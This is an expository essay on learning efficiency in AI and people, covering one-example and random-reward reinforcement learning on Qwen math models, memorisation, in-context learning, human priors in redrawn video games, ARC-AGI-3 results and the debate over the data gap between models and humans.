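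By step 1,860 the model had written about 1.9 million answers, but their rewards don't add up to hundreds of thousands of bits, because they all depend on one number. Anyone who knew the answers and the number 12.8 could fill in every reward. The model already gave 12.8 a probability of 1/16, so finding out that this was the wanted answer supplied

−log₂(1/16) = 4 bits.

The text of the problem adds at most a few hundred bits of information, and choosing one problem out of 1,209 adds about ten. Wang and colleagues also reported the saved version of the model that did best on the tests, and choosing among a hundred versions adds up to seven more bits.

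Four bits can distinguish only sixteen alternatives, which is too little information to describe algebra, geometry and number theory, all of which improved. So the training could have this effect only if the original model could easily be changed into something close to the better one.

This argument has a gap, because a learner can gain skill by computation as well as from information. A chess program can become very strong by playing against itself, though the rules of chess fit on a page. But those rules determine who won each game, so the program gets relevant feedback on everything it tries, while the wind problem's reward provides no feedback on a proof in geometry.

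### Rewards with nothing to teach

Wang and colleagues concluded that the ability was already in the base model and that training brought it out. They also trained the model on the wind problem with the wrong answer or without any reward. These are the best MATH500 scores from each run.

| Training on the wind problem | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Reward for 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Reward for 12.7 | 73.4% |
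| Reward for 4, which is wrong | 57.0% |
| Reward for a seven-digit number that the model never guesses | 64.4% |
| No reward, only the bonus for varied output | 63.4% |

The model never earned the reward for the seven-digit number, so the rewards gave it no information, yet it made nearly three quarters of the full gain. Training for 20 steps with only the bonus for varied output worked about as well, but with more steps the output became random and the score fell to zero.

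Part of the explanation is that the original model often failed to finish. It put its final answer in a box, as instructed, on only 60 per cent of MATH500 problems, and around 40 per cent of its responses ended in repetition. Rewarding it for any boxed answer, right or wrong, raised its score to 65.4 per cent. After 60 steps of ordinary training on the wind problem, it boxed its answer 97 per cent of the time and scored 69.8 per cent, so most of the gain came in those first steps. Wang and colleagues also used a second language model to look for correct answers that were not boxed, but it found very few more.

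The 36.0 per cent therefore understates what the model could do. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a version already trained to follow instructions, scored 73.4 per cent before this training and 74.6 after it. Training on one problem raised the base model's MATH500 score to about the level the Instruct version had already reached.

### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) went further by giving rewards at random. They used the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500 (the same test) before training. They trained it on a large set of problems, except in one run, which used a single problem.

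| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| For the correct answer | 29.1 |
| For the correct answer, with one training problem | 26.0 |
| For a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| At random, half the time | 21.4 |
| For any boxed answer | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics. They worked partly because the model already tended to write Python code in its answers. Before training, 65 per cent of its answers contained code. It could not run the code, so it made up the output, often accurately. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for answers without it. After training with random rewards, more than 90 per cent of answers contained code. If the model had written code for every problem and been right as often as its earlier answers with code, it would have scored 60.9 per cent, which accounts for about half the gain.

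Shao and colleagues checked this by making models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". With no training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent. It lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that doesn't have the habit, from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over its standard prompt, also with no training.

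Random rewards push each choice up as often as down, so it is still odd that they strengthen a habit. Shao and colleagues attribute this to a safety limit in GRPO, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example. Suppose the algorithm limits each round of updates to changing the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) by about 20 per cent. Once the probability has risen past the upper limit, only downward pushes count, and once it has fallen below the lower limit, only upward pushes count. A token with a probability of 0.85 can never pass its upper limit, which would be 1.02, but it can fall below the lower one. On average, random pushes therefore make likely tokens even likelier. A token with a probability of 0.5 can cross both limits, so random pushes do not favour it in this way.

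When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, random rewards didn't produce the same improvement in 650 steps, though some runs got better or worse by chance. Other researchers think the limit has too small an effect to explain the gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on flawed rewards, calls the question open.

### Other models and familiar problems

Both effects depend strongly on the model. Shao and colleagues found that random and wrong rewards nearly always failed to improve Llama models and OLMo2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. They also repeated the one-problem training on ten models, and it worked consistently on the Qwen family but, with a few exceptions, did nothing for the others. Wang and colleagues had found a similar difference. Training on the wind problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score only from 40.8 to 45.8 per cent, though training on all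 1,209 problems did no better, reaching 43.2 per cent.

Qwen2.5-Math had also seen some of the test problems. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, and Llama3.1-8B in 3.8 per cent. The general Qwen2.5-7B model, given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", completed the question and then solved it correctly. Neither Qwen2.5-Math-7B nor Llama3.1-8B reproduced any problems from LiveMathBench, a test released later.

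Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions that no model could have memorised. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on these only when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded on longer calculations. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards mainly help the model retrieve memorised answers.

Memorisation probably inflates the MATH500 results of the one-problem experiment, because its smaller model was pretrained on the same text. Training on the wind problem raised that model's score on the 2025 AIME, a competition held after the model's release, only from 4.6 to 7.1 per cent, which is less than one extra problem in thirty. But memorised answers can't easily explain why models do better when they write code. Whether the model was recalling an answer or using a method, it had learned that answer or method before it trained on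 the wind problem.

The arithmetic experiment also provides the best evidence in this group for new learning. After training on 700 expressions with accurate rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better than the best of sixteen attempts by the original model. This doesn't prove that the skill was new, because the original model might have matched that result with more attempts, but the rewards in this experiment did carry information about the task.

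### What pretraining has to supply first

If training brings out abilities a model already has, its effect should depend on how much pretraining the model has had. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested this on copies of OLMo-2 saved at successive stages of pretraining. Two copies both scored 3.5 per cent on newly generated arithmetic problems before this training, but with the same training and correct rewards their best runs reached 8.5 and 55 per cent, so the initial scores did not show how much each copy could improve.

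They also compared a copy of the model from the end of the main pretraining phase with one from just after the start of the next phase, which used more task-focused text. Both copies trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, so only the starting weights differed. When the answers came from the earlier copy, the earlier copy gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the answers came from the later copy, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7.

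Because the problems were new, memorised test answers can't explain these gains. But the averages are far below the best results. One run took the later copy from 13.5 to 80 per cent, while others gained little or got worse. Training on random rewards is partly a random walk, and picking the best of sixteen runs requires knowing the correct answers. That choice can supply four bits of information, as much as the answer to the wind problem did.

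Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B on single problems and tested it on other subjects. Training on one elementary algebra problem raised its biology score from 5.1 to 51.7 per cent, while training on the thousands of problems in the MATH data set raised it to 31.4 per cent. The algebra problem contains no biology. Much of the test was multiple choice, and 5.1 per cent is lower than one would expect from guessing on such questions. The original model was therefore probably failing to give usable answers, as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had, and much of the gain may likewise come from correcting that failure.

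Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the places in an answer where training makes a difference. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on thousands of problems, which raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They then let the untrained model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. These substitutions affected about 4 per cent of tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Making the untrained model begin with the trained model's usual first word, "Alright", recovered 35 per cent.

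This is consistent with the untrained model already having most of the ability it needed. But the answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4 per cent is about 250 token choices per answer, and training may have taught the model to choose well at exactly those points. With 256 attempts at each problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5 per cent of the problems and the trained model alone solved 61.4 per cent, which suggests that training also made the model less likely to try some approaches that work.

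### The same problem in the prompt

A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. The prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question, and the model continues the pattern. Wang and colleagues put the wind problem, with a model-written solution, before each test question.

| | No example | Wind problem in the prompt | Trained on the wind problem |
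|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0% | 59.0% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0% | 75.4% | 79.2% |

For the larger model, the prompt alone gave most of the gain on MATH500 and did better than training on three of the other five tests. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat this kind of prompting, which requires no training. Averaged over the six tests, the larger model scored 40.2 per cent after training on the wind problem and 37.4 per cent with the prompt alone.

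Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explain how a model could learn from a prompt. A pretraining document usually keeps to one subject and style, which they call its concept. To predict the next word well, the model has to infer the concept from the words so far. A prompt full of examples looks like another document, so the model infers its concept in the same way. Networks trained on invented tasks learn to make the same kind of Bayesian prediction, but here the concepts come from pretraining documents instead of a designer's program.

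Suppose a model initially assigns 10,000 times as much probability to a prompt being ordinary prose as to its being a list of film reviews with ratings. If each example is 20 times as probable in a list of reviews as in ordinary prose, the odds in favour of the list are 0.8 to 1 after three examples and 16 to 1 after four. Four examples are enough because the model had already learned what such lists look like. If it had initially assigned them zero probability, no number of examples would have helped.

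Xie and colleagues tested their account on a small artificial data set in which a hidden concept determined how each document unfolded. Transformers and LSTMs trained on it learned from examples in prompts when the concept had appeared in the training documents, but failed to extrapolate to concepts that had not.

Other evidence fits less well with the idea that models choose among familiar tasks. A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), describes experiments in which transformers learned from prompts kinds of function that were absent from their pretraining. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large language models break a rule that Bayesian learners must obey when the order of the examples doesn't matter. The rule is that a learner's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing the next example, since otherwise it should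 already have changed its prediction. Large models also solve unpublished ARC puzzles, so if they do choose among familiar tasks, those tasks must include many new combinations of familiar parts.

### Selecting among existing options

In the principles and parameters theory, the sentences a child hears only have to set switches that are already there. Setting twenty two-way switches takes only 20 bits, so a few simple sentences could have a very large effect. The four bits from the wind problem had a large effect for the same reason.

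The sentences a child hears have to be relevant to the grammatical switch they set. She learns that verbs go before objects by hearing them in that order. In the training experiments, by contrast, a geometry problem improved algebra, and random rewards produced most of the improvement that correct ones did. If random noise could set a child's switches, children in the same community would not end up with the same grammar. The training acted more like a push towards whatever the model was already inclined to do than like evidence about mathematics, and in Qwen's case those inclinations happened to be useful.

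The comparison also fails because linguists who hold this theory think the options are innate, whereas the Qwen models learned theirs from as many as 36 trillion tokens of text, millions of times what a child hears by the age of three. In Pearl's terms, the model's knowledge was prior to the wind problem but not innate, so the model's success can't support the view that the corresponding knowledge in children is innate.

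The saved copies of OLMo-2 show the model acquiring the options during training. Mao and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers did little to improve copies from early in pretraining. In later copies, correct rewards worked but random ones were still weak. Random rewards sometimes produced large gains, but only in copies from the final, task-focused phase. All the copies had the same design and number of weights, but the early ones had been trained on less text.

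## People and machines learning new video games, and the dispute over sample efficiency

Like the later saved copies of OLMo-2, a person who starts a new task has already learned a great deal. Researchers can't return a person to an earlier stage of learning, but they can redraw a video game so that much of what players know no longer helps them. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) did this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* to find out why people learn games so much faster than machines.

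Dubey and colleagues started with a small game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. Players got no instructions and no score, only a signal when they finished. Forty people took, on average, just under a minute and about 3,000 actions. The researchers then replaced the pictures with meaningless textures without changing the game's structure, and another forty people took two minutes and about 6,500 actions. A learning program with a built-in reward for meeting surprises took about 4 million actions on either version.

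The program needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people did on the original game, and about 600 times as many on the redrawn one. Recognising ladders and princesses accounts for a factor of only about two. The rest of the gap must come from other things people know or from a better way of learning.

### Hiding one kind of knowledge at a time

For the main experiment, Dubey and colleagues made a larger game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and a pink enemy. They tested each version on a different group of 120 people.

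| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need unusual key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Meaning hidden: objects are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Meaning swapped: enemies look like coins, ladders like fire | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Uses hidden: empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Uses hidden, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
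| Meaning hidden, and decoy blocks cover every platform | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Another version turned the whole screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, and one more reversed the arrow keys. Each took people about three minutes.

Players used the pictures to guess the goal. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When the key and door were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did.

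Dubey and colleagues conclude that two general expectations, that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike, matter more than specific knowledge such as "keys open doors". They add that infants acquire the more important expectations earlier, beginning with a primitive notion of objects at about two months. But this ranking is less secure because the versions of the game overlap. Hiding what objects meant multiplied the playing time by 2.4, and adding decoys as well multiplied it by a further 1.8. Hiding what objects could be used for multiplied it by 2.6, and removing similarity as well multiplied it by a further 1.6. Judged by these separate increases, specific knowledge mattered at least as much as the general expectations.

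The 20-minute figure probably understates the difficulty of the last version, because many players gave up, and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing. Many who finished said they could do so only by memorising the game. These players still knew that things fall down and that the left arrow moves them left.

People might have been slower because the redrawn games were harder to see. To check, Dubey and colleagues made similar changes to the small game and gave it to the learning program, since the large one was too hard for it. Hiding meaning, objects or uses made no significant difference to the program, so the changes had slowed people by making their knowledge useless. Removing similarity nearly doubled the number of actions the program needed, which Dubey and colleagues attribute to its convolutional network's built-in bias towards treating similar-looking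 things alike.

Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues put a princess in plain view and hid rewards in the empty space. Thirty people went straight to the princess, and reaching her ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A program that expects objects and goals

If prior knowledge explains people's speed, a program with similar knowledge should learn about as fast. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built such a program, called EMPA, and compared it with 300 people on 90 simple games. In one game, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. Every object appeared as a plain block whose colour varied from person to person, so people had no pictures to help them either. People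 still learned most games within 1,000 actions.

EMPA describes each game with three kinds of rule: how each class of object moves, what happens when two objects touch, and what wins or loses the game. It considers fourteen kinds of contact event, such as pushing, destroying and picking up. It also assumes that the same contact always has the same effect and that all objects of a class behave alike. If a red block destroys the player's character once, EMPA predicts that every red block in the game will do the same. It plans its moves by simulating the game under the best rules found so far, and it steers towards objects it hasn't yet touched.

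With ten classes of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions, and EMPA starts with the same weight on each. The number of yes/no answers needed to single out one description grows with the logarithm of that count, so 125 would be enough if each answer halved the list. A single touch can give several such answers.

Tsividis and colleagues measured efficiency as

(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / actions taken).

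EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games and better than people's on roughly two thirds of them. DDQN, a standard deep-learning program of the time that was trained from scratch, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

EMPA had a lot of help, though. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't have to interpret images. More importantly, its rules come from a subset of the Video Game Description Language, in which the test's competition games are written. EMPA's hypothesis class was therefore a near-true class, much like the list of grammars that Perfors and colleagues gave their learner. Tsividis and colleagues say it's an open question whether the approach would work as well in environments that match the program's assumptions less closely.

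The EMPA study included ablations of how the model explores and plans. When EMPA explored by random moves instead of seeking objects it hadn't touched, it failed many games completely, about as often as DDQN did. Knowing what kinds of rules to expect wasn't enough without a way to look for the evidence. But all the ablated versions kept the description language, so the study doesn't show how much of EMPA's success came from that language.

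DDQN is also an old and weak comparison. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, learns a model of a game from the screen and trains inside that model. After the equivalent of two hours of play, it beat the human reference score on 15 of 26 Atari games with no built-in knowledge of keys or ladders. So part of the original gap came from poor learning algorithms. But on Private Eye, a detective game with very few rewards, it scored 100 points against about 70,000 for people. Prior knowledge of what is worth trying should help most in games like this.

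### New games in 2026

ARC Prize acknowledges that ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions that followed ARC's grid puzzles, borrows its scoring from Tsividis and colleagues. The foundation describes the games' design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The designers let the games rely only on knowledge of objects, basic geometry, simple physics and things that act with a purpose. They banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", which excluded much of the meaning that Dubey and colleagues had to mask. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people and AI systems receive the same brief prompt and list of actions.

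The score compares the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline. *Schema* (2026), which tests an agent that writes programs to model unknown games, gives the credit for each completed level as

min(1.15, (h / a)²),

where h is the human baseline and a is the agent's number of actions. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as people gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so an agent that finishes the first three of five levels at the human pace scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40 per cent.

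ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public and kept 135. Ten people attempted each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. Designers revised or dropped the rest. This selection means the games suit human expectations, which gives people an advantage they couldn't have on games in general under the no-free-lunch theorems.

In March 2026 the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent. Researchers at Duke University raised a model's score by adding a harness, which is software that manages the model's input, memory and tools. They designed theirs around three of the public games. On a variant of another game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent without the harness and 97.1 per cent with it. On yet another, it scored 0.0 per cent either way. The designers had built knowledge into the harness that suited some of the games.

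Some of the early failures may have been due more to the format than to slow learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports a test on text versions of five public games, which used short strings instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, cleared every level of all five, with a median of 24 steps compared with 23 for people. The comparison is loose, because the public games are easier and text can't reproduce spatial puzzles exactly. Text also prevents people from using the visual habits that help them, much as Dubey's textures did.

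In September, GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the benchmark, and ARC Prize found that it used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even once AI systems could finish the games. Astra wrote itself notes in a compact shorthand that recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. These notes are the same sort of model that EMPA builds, but Astra was not given the language for them.

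By November, ARC Prize listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent. Skill at grid puzzles didn't guarantee skill at games. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 2.55 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

The best models now need less experience than people do on this kind of task, but their scores don't count what they practised on beforehand. ARC Prize thinks developers of large models have trained them, deliberately or not, on large numbers of tasks resembling the earlier ARC puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, and repeat this millions of times. The scores can't show whether models have had similar training on games.

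### A gap of up to a million times

*The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, 2026) compares how much data people and AI models learn from in total. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading AI models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as many, which Patel calls "close to a million fold difference". He adds that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that even counting the teenager's 16 years of everyday experience, self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times as much data. He concludes that AI has improved mainly through more and better data, and that it isn't clear models have become much better at learning from each example.

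Samuel Knoche, who writes about AI online, disagrees and thinks most of the apparent gap comes from unfair comparisons. He describes a teenager's driving lessons as fine-tuning after about two decades of pretraining. He gives a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years of driving around the clock would still be nearly 900 times the teenager's 20 hours. Knoche also accepts that some algorithmic ideas are missing, so he still sees a gap, but a smaller one.

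The million-fold figure is flawed regardless of priors, because sample efficiency can be meaningfully compared only between learners that reach the same level of performance, and the two Patel compares don't. A language model can write code in dozens of languages, summarise case law and translate between Finnish and Korean, and no adult can do all three. Developers also train on trillions of tokens because text is cheap, so the total doesn't show that every skill requires that many.

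The gap in language exposure can be much smaller for a single skill and still be large. GPT-2 was trained on roughly 150 times as much language as a five-year-old has heard, and it scored about as well on English yes/no questions, though the children's test was harder. A model of the same design had failed when trained on far less text, so the gap for this rule could be a factor of hundreds.

### What evolution could have written down

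One explanation of the gap is that evolution did the pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold the result. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but that allows a whole byte for each base pair. There are only four kinds, so two bits are enough, and three billion base pairs hold

3,000,000,000 × 2 / 8 = 750,000,000 bytes,

or 750 megabytes. Only 1 to 2 per cent of this codes for proteins. The largest AI models take up terabytes, thousands of times as much. A child inherits more than a sequence of letters, since a genome needs a working cell to read it, but even ten times as much information would come to only 7.5 gigabytes.

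This is a good argument against the idea that people are born with something like a trained network's weights, but a poor one against strong innate biases, because a short rule can exclude an enormous number of hypotheses. If the learner with ten yes/no attributes is told that three particular ones never matter, the number of possible categories falls from 2^1024 to 2^128. There are 120 ways to choose three attributes out of ten, so the message takes about seven bits, and it saves the learner 896 bits. Similarly, McCoy and Griffiths's 21-kilobyte program for generating languages let a network learn formal languages from about a tenth as many strings.

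The size of the genome limits what knowledge can be innate. Seven bits are enough to specify that an attribute is irrelevant, but no short rule can specify the vocabulary of English or the layout of a particular town, so people have to learn such things. A bias towards objects, or towards causes that work by contact, could be short enough to inherit.

Patel suggests that evolution found good hyperparameters, the settings that designers choose before training, and good loss functions, which define what a learner tries to improve. Both affect which generalisation a learner prefers, so both are inductive biases. His disagreement with the evolutionary explanation is about whether people inherit stored knowledge or a better way of learning. The length of the genome favours the second, but it doesn't show what that way of learning is, and nobody has yet written it as a program.

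### What unlimited parameters would save

Larger models need less data to reach the same performance, and the brain is larger than any current model. Patel puts it at about 100 trillion synapses, against roughly 5 trillion parameters for the largest models. Size might therefore explain the gap. To test this, he uses the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022 to language models of many sizes. It takes its name from a larger model that they then trained to test its predictions:

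L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

L is the model's average penalty when it predicts the next token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the penalty that no model can remove. The fitted exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Patel gives the answer as a factor of about ten. The derivation is short:

1. The computing power needed for training is proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of it, the penalty is lowest when αA / N^α = βB / D^β.
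2. At that point the parameter term A / N^α is 0.28 / 0.34, or 0.82, times as large as the data term B / D^β.
3. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term vanishes. The data term can then grow to 1.82 times its size without making the total any worse.
4. The data term grows as the data shrink, in proportion to 1 / D^0.28. The model can therefore manage with fewer tokens by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), which is about 8.5.

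The constants A, B and E cancel, so the reduction in data is the same at every scale. It also isn't very sensitive to the exponents. If both were 0.35, the factor would be about 7. A model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses, 20 times as many as now, would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 4.5. Even with unlimited parameters, a 50,000-fold gap in data would still be about 6,000-fold.

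The calculation is right, but it applies only to bigger models of the same kind, trained in the same way. The formula adds the two terms, so it assumes that extra parameters never help a model get more out of each token. It also comes from models that mostly had more tokens than parameters, whereas a person has about 500,000 synapses for every word heard or read. The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that brains learn well in this regime. It suggests using very large steps to train extremely large networks on small, varied and carefully filtered data sets. If that worked, the formula would no longer be a guide.

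The formula also measures how well a model predicts text, which language models already do better than people. Human learning is therefore not quite a case of reaching "the same loss" with less data.

### Sight, hearing and the count of tokens

Another reply to Patel is that children learn from much more than words. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from recordings of guinea-pig retinas, that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. By the age of twelve, a child has been awake for about 200 million seconds, which gives 2 × 10¹⁵ bits. The largest Qwen models trained on 36 trillion tokens, or perhaps 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bits at four bits each, so on this count the child has had about 14 times as much data. Patel, who counts in tokens, credits people with tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood, far fewer than the models. Most of what the eye sends is repetitive, so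 the raw count overstates the child's data, but nobody knows by how much.

Patel's argument is better than either count. Blind people get almost none of this visual data and deaf people hear no speech, yet both are as intelligent as everyone else. If a learner can succeed without some data, that data can't explain its success.

This works well for language and general reasoning, and it agrees with the evidence that blind children learn to talk. It doesn't work for driving, where years of seeing things move are the relevant experience. Blind children also have their other senses, so they still handle objects, walk into furniture and find out what happens when a cup drops. The evidence from blind children therefore shows that no single sense is essential, but not that a learner could manage with words alone.

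Patel's claim about deaf people is weaker. He says that those who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens. But he cites no measurements, and signed conversation is also a full source of language. Even if he is right, this would show that the gap in language data is wider but wouldn't explain what makes up for it.

### Data for one more skill

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the view that priors explain the gap comes from models that have already been pretrained. Educated people learn related skills quickly, and Patel points out that nobody needs a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. But AI companies pay hundreds of experts for each skill to write examples, marking schemes and explanations. One job advertisement sought specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. During reinforcement learning, a model may also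 attempt a task hundreds or thousands of times, where a student would try it once or twice. If a rich prior were enough, a pretrained model should need far fewer examples and attempts.

However, the number of examples companies buy doesn't show how many models need. A company that sells a model to millions of people will pay for examples that make it slightly more reliable, even if a few had already taught it the basics. Attempts also aren't the same as data. The model trained on the wind problem made a huge number of attempts at one question, and most of its gain came from abilities it already had.

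That explanation also supports part of Patel's argument. He argues that reinforcement learning can only reinforce a solution that the model already has some chance of producing, which is why companies need experts to demonstrate the skills it lacks. The experiments on saved copies of OLMo-2 fit this, since the same rewards did little for copies from early in pretraining. So pretraining on trillions of tokens makes some skills easy to bring out, but others still have to be taught at length, and the model doesn't gain the general readiness to learn that people get from much less experience.

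Models that learn within a prompt or a game, without changing their weights, look much better. Astra worked out unfamiliar games in about half as many actions as people, from a prompt that didn't explain the rules. But those games have fixed rules, a definite end and immediate consequences for every move. Polishing a document has none of these, and a model can't try a hundred versions to see what happens. A fair test of Patel's claim would teach people and a pretrained model the same unfamiliar skill, one more like polishing a document than playing a game, give both the same examples and corrections, and count how many each needed. The figures that Patel and his critics cite can't settle the claim because they come from training budgets and estimates of lifetime experience.
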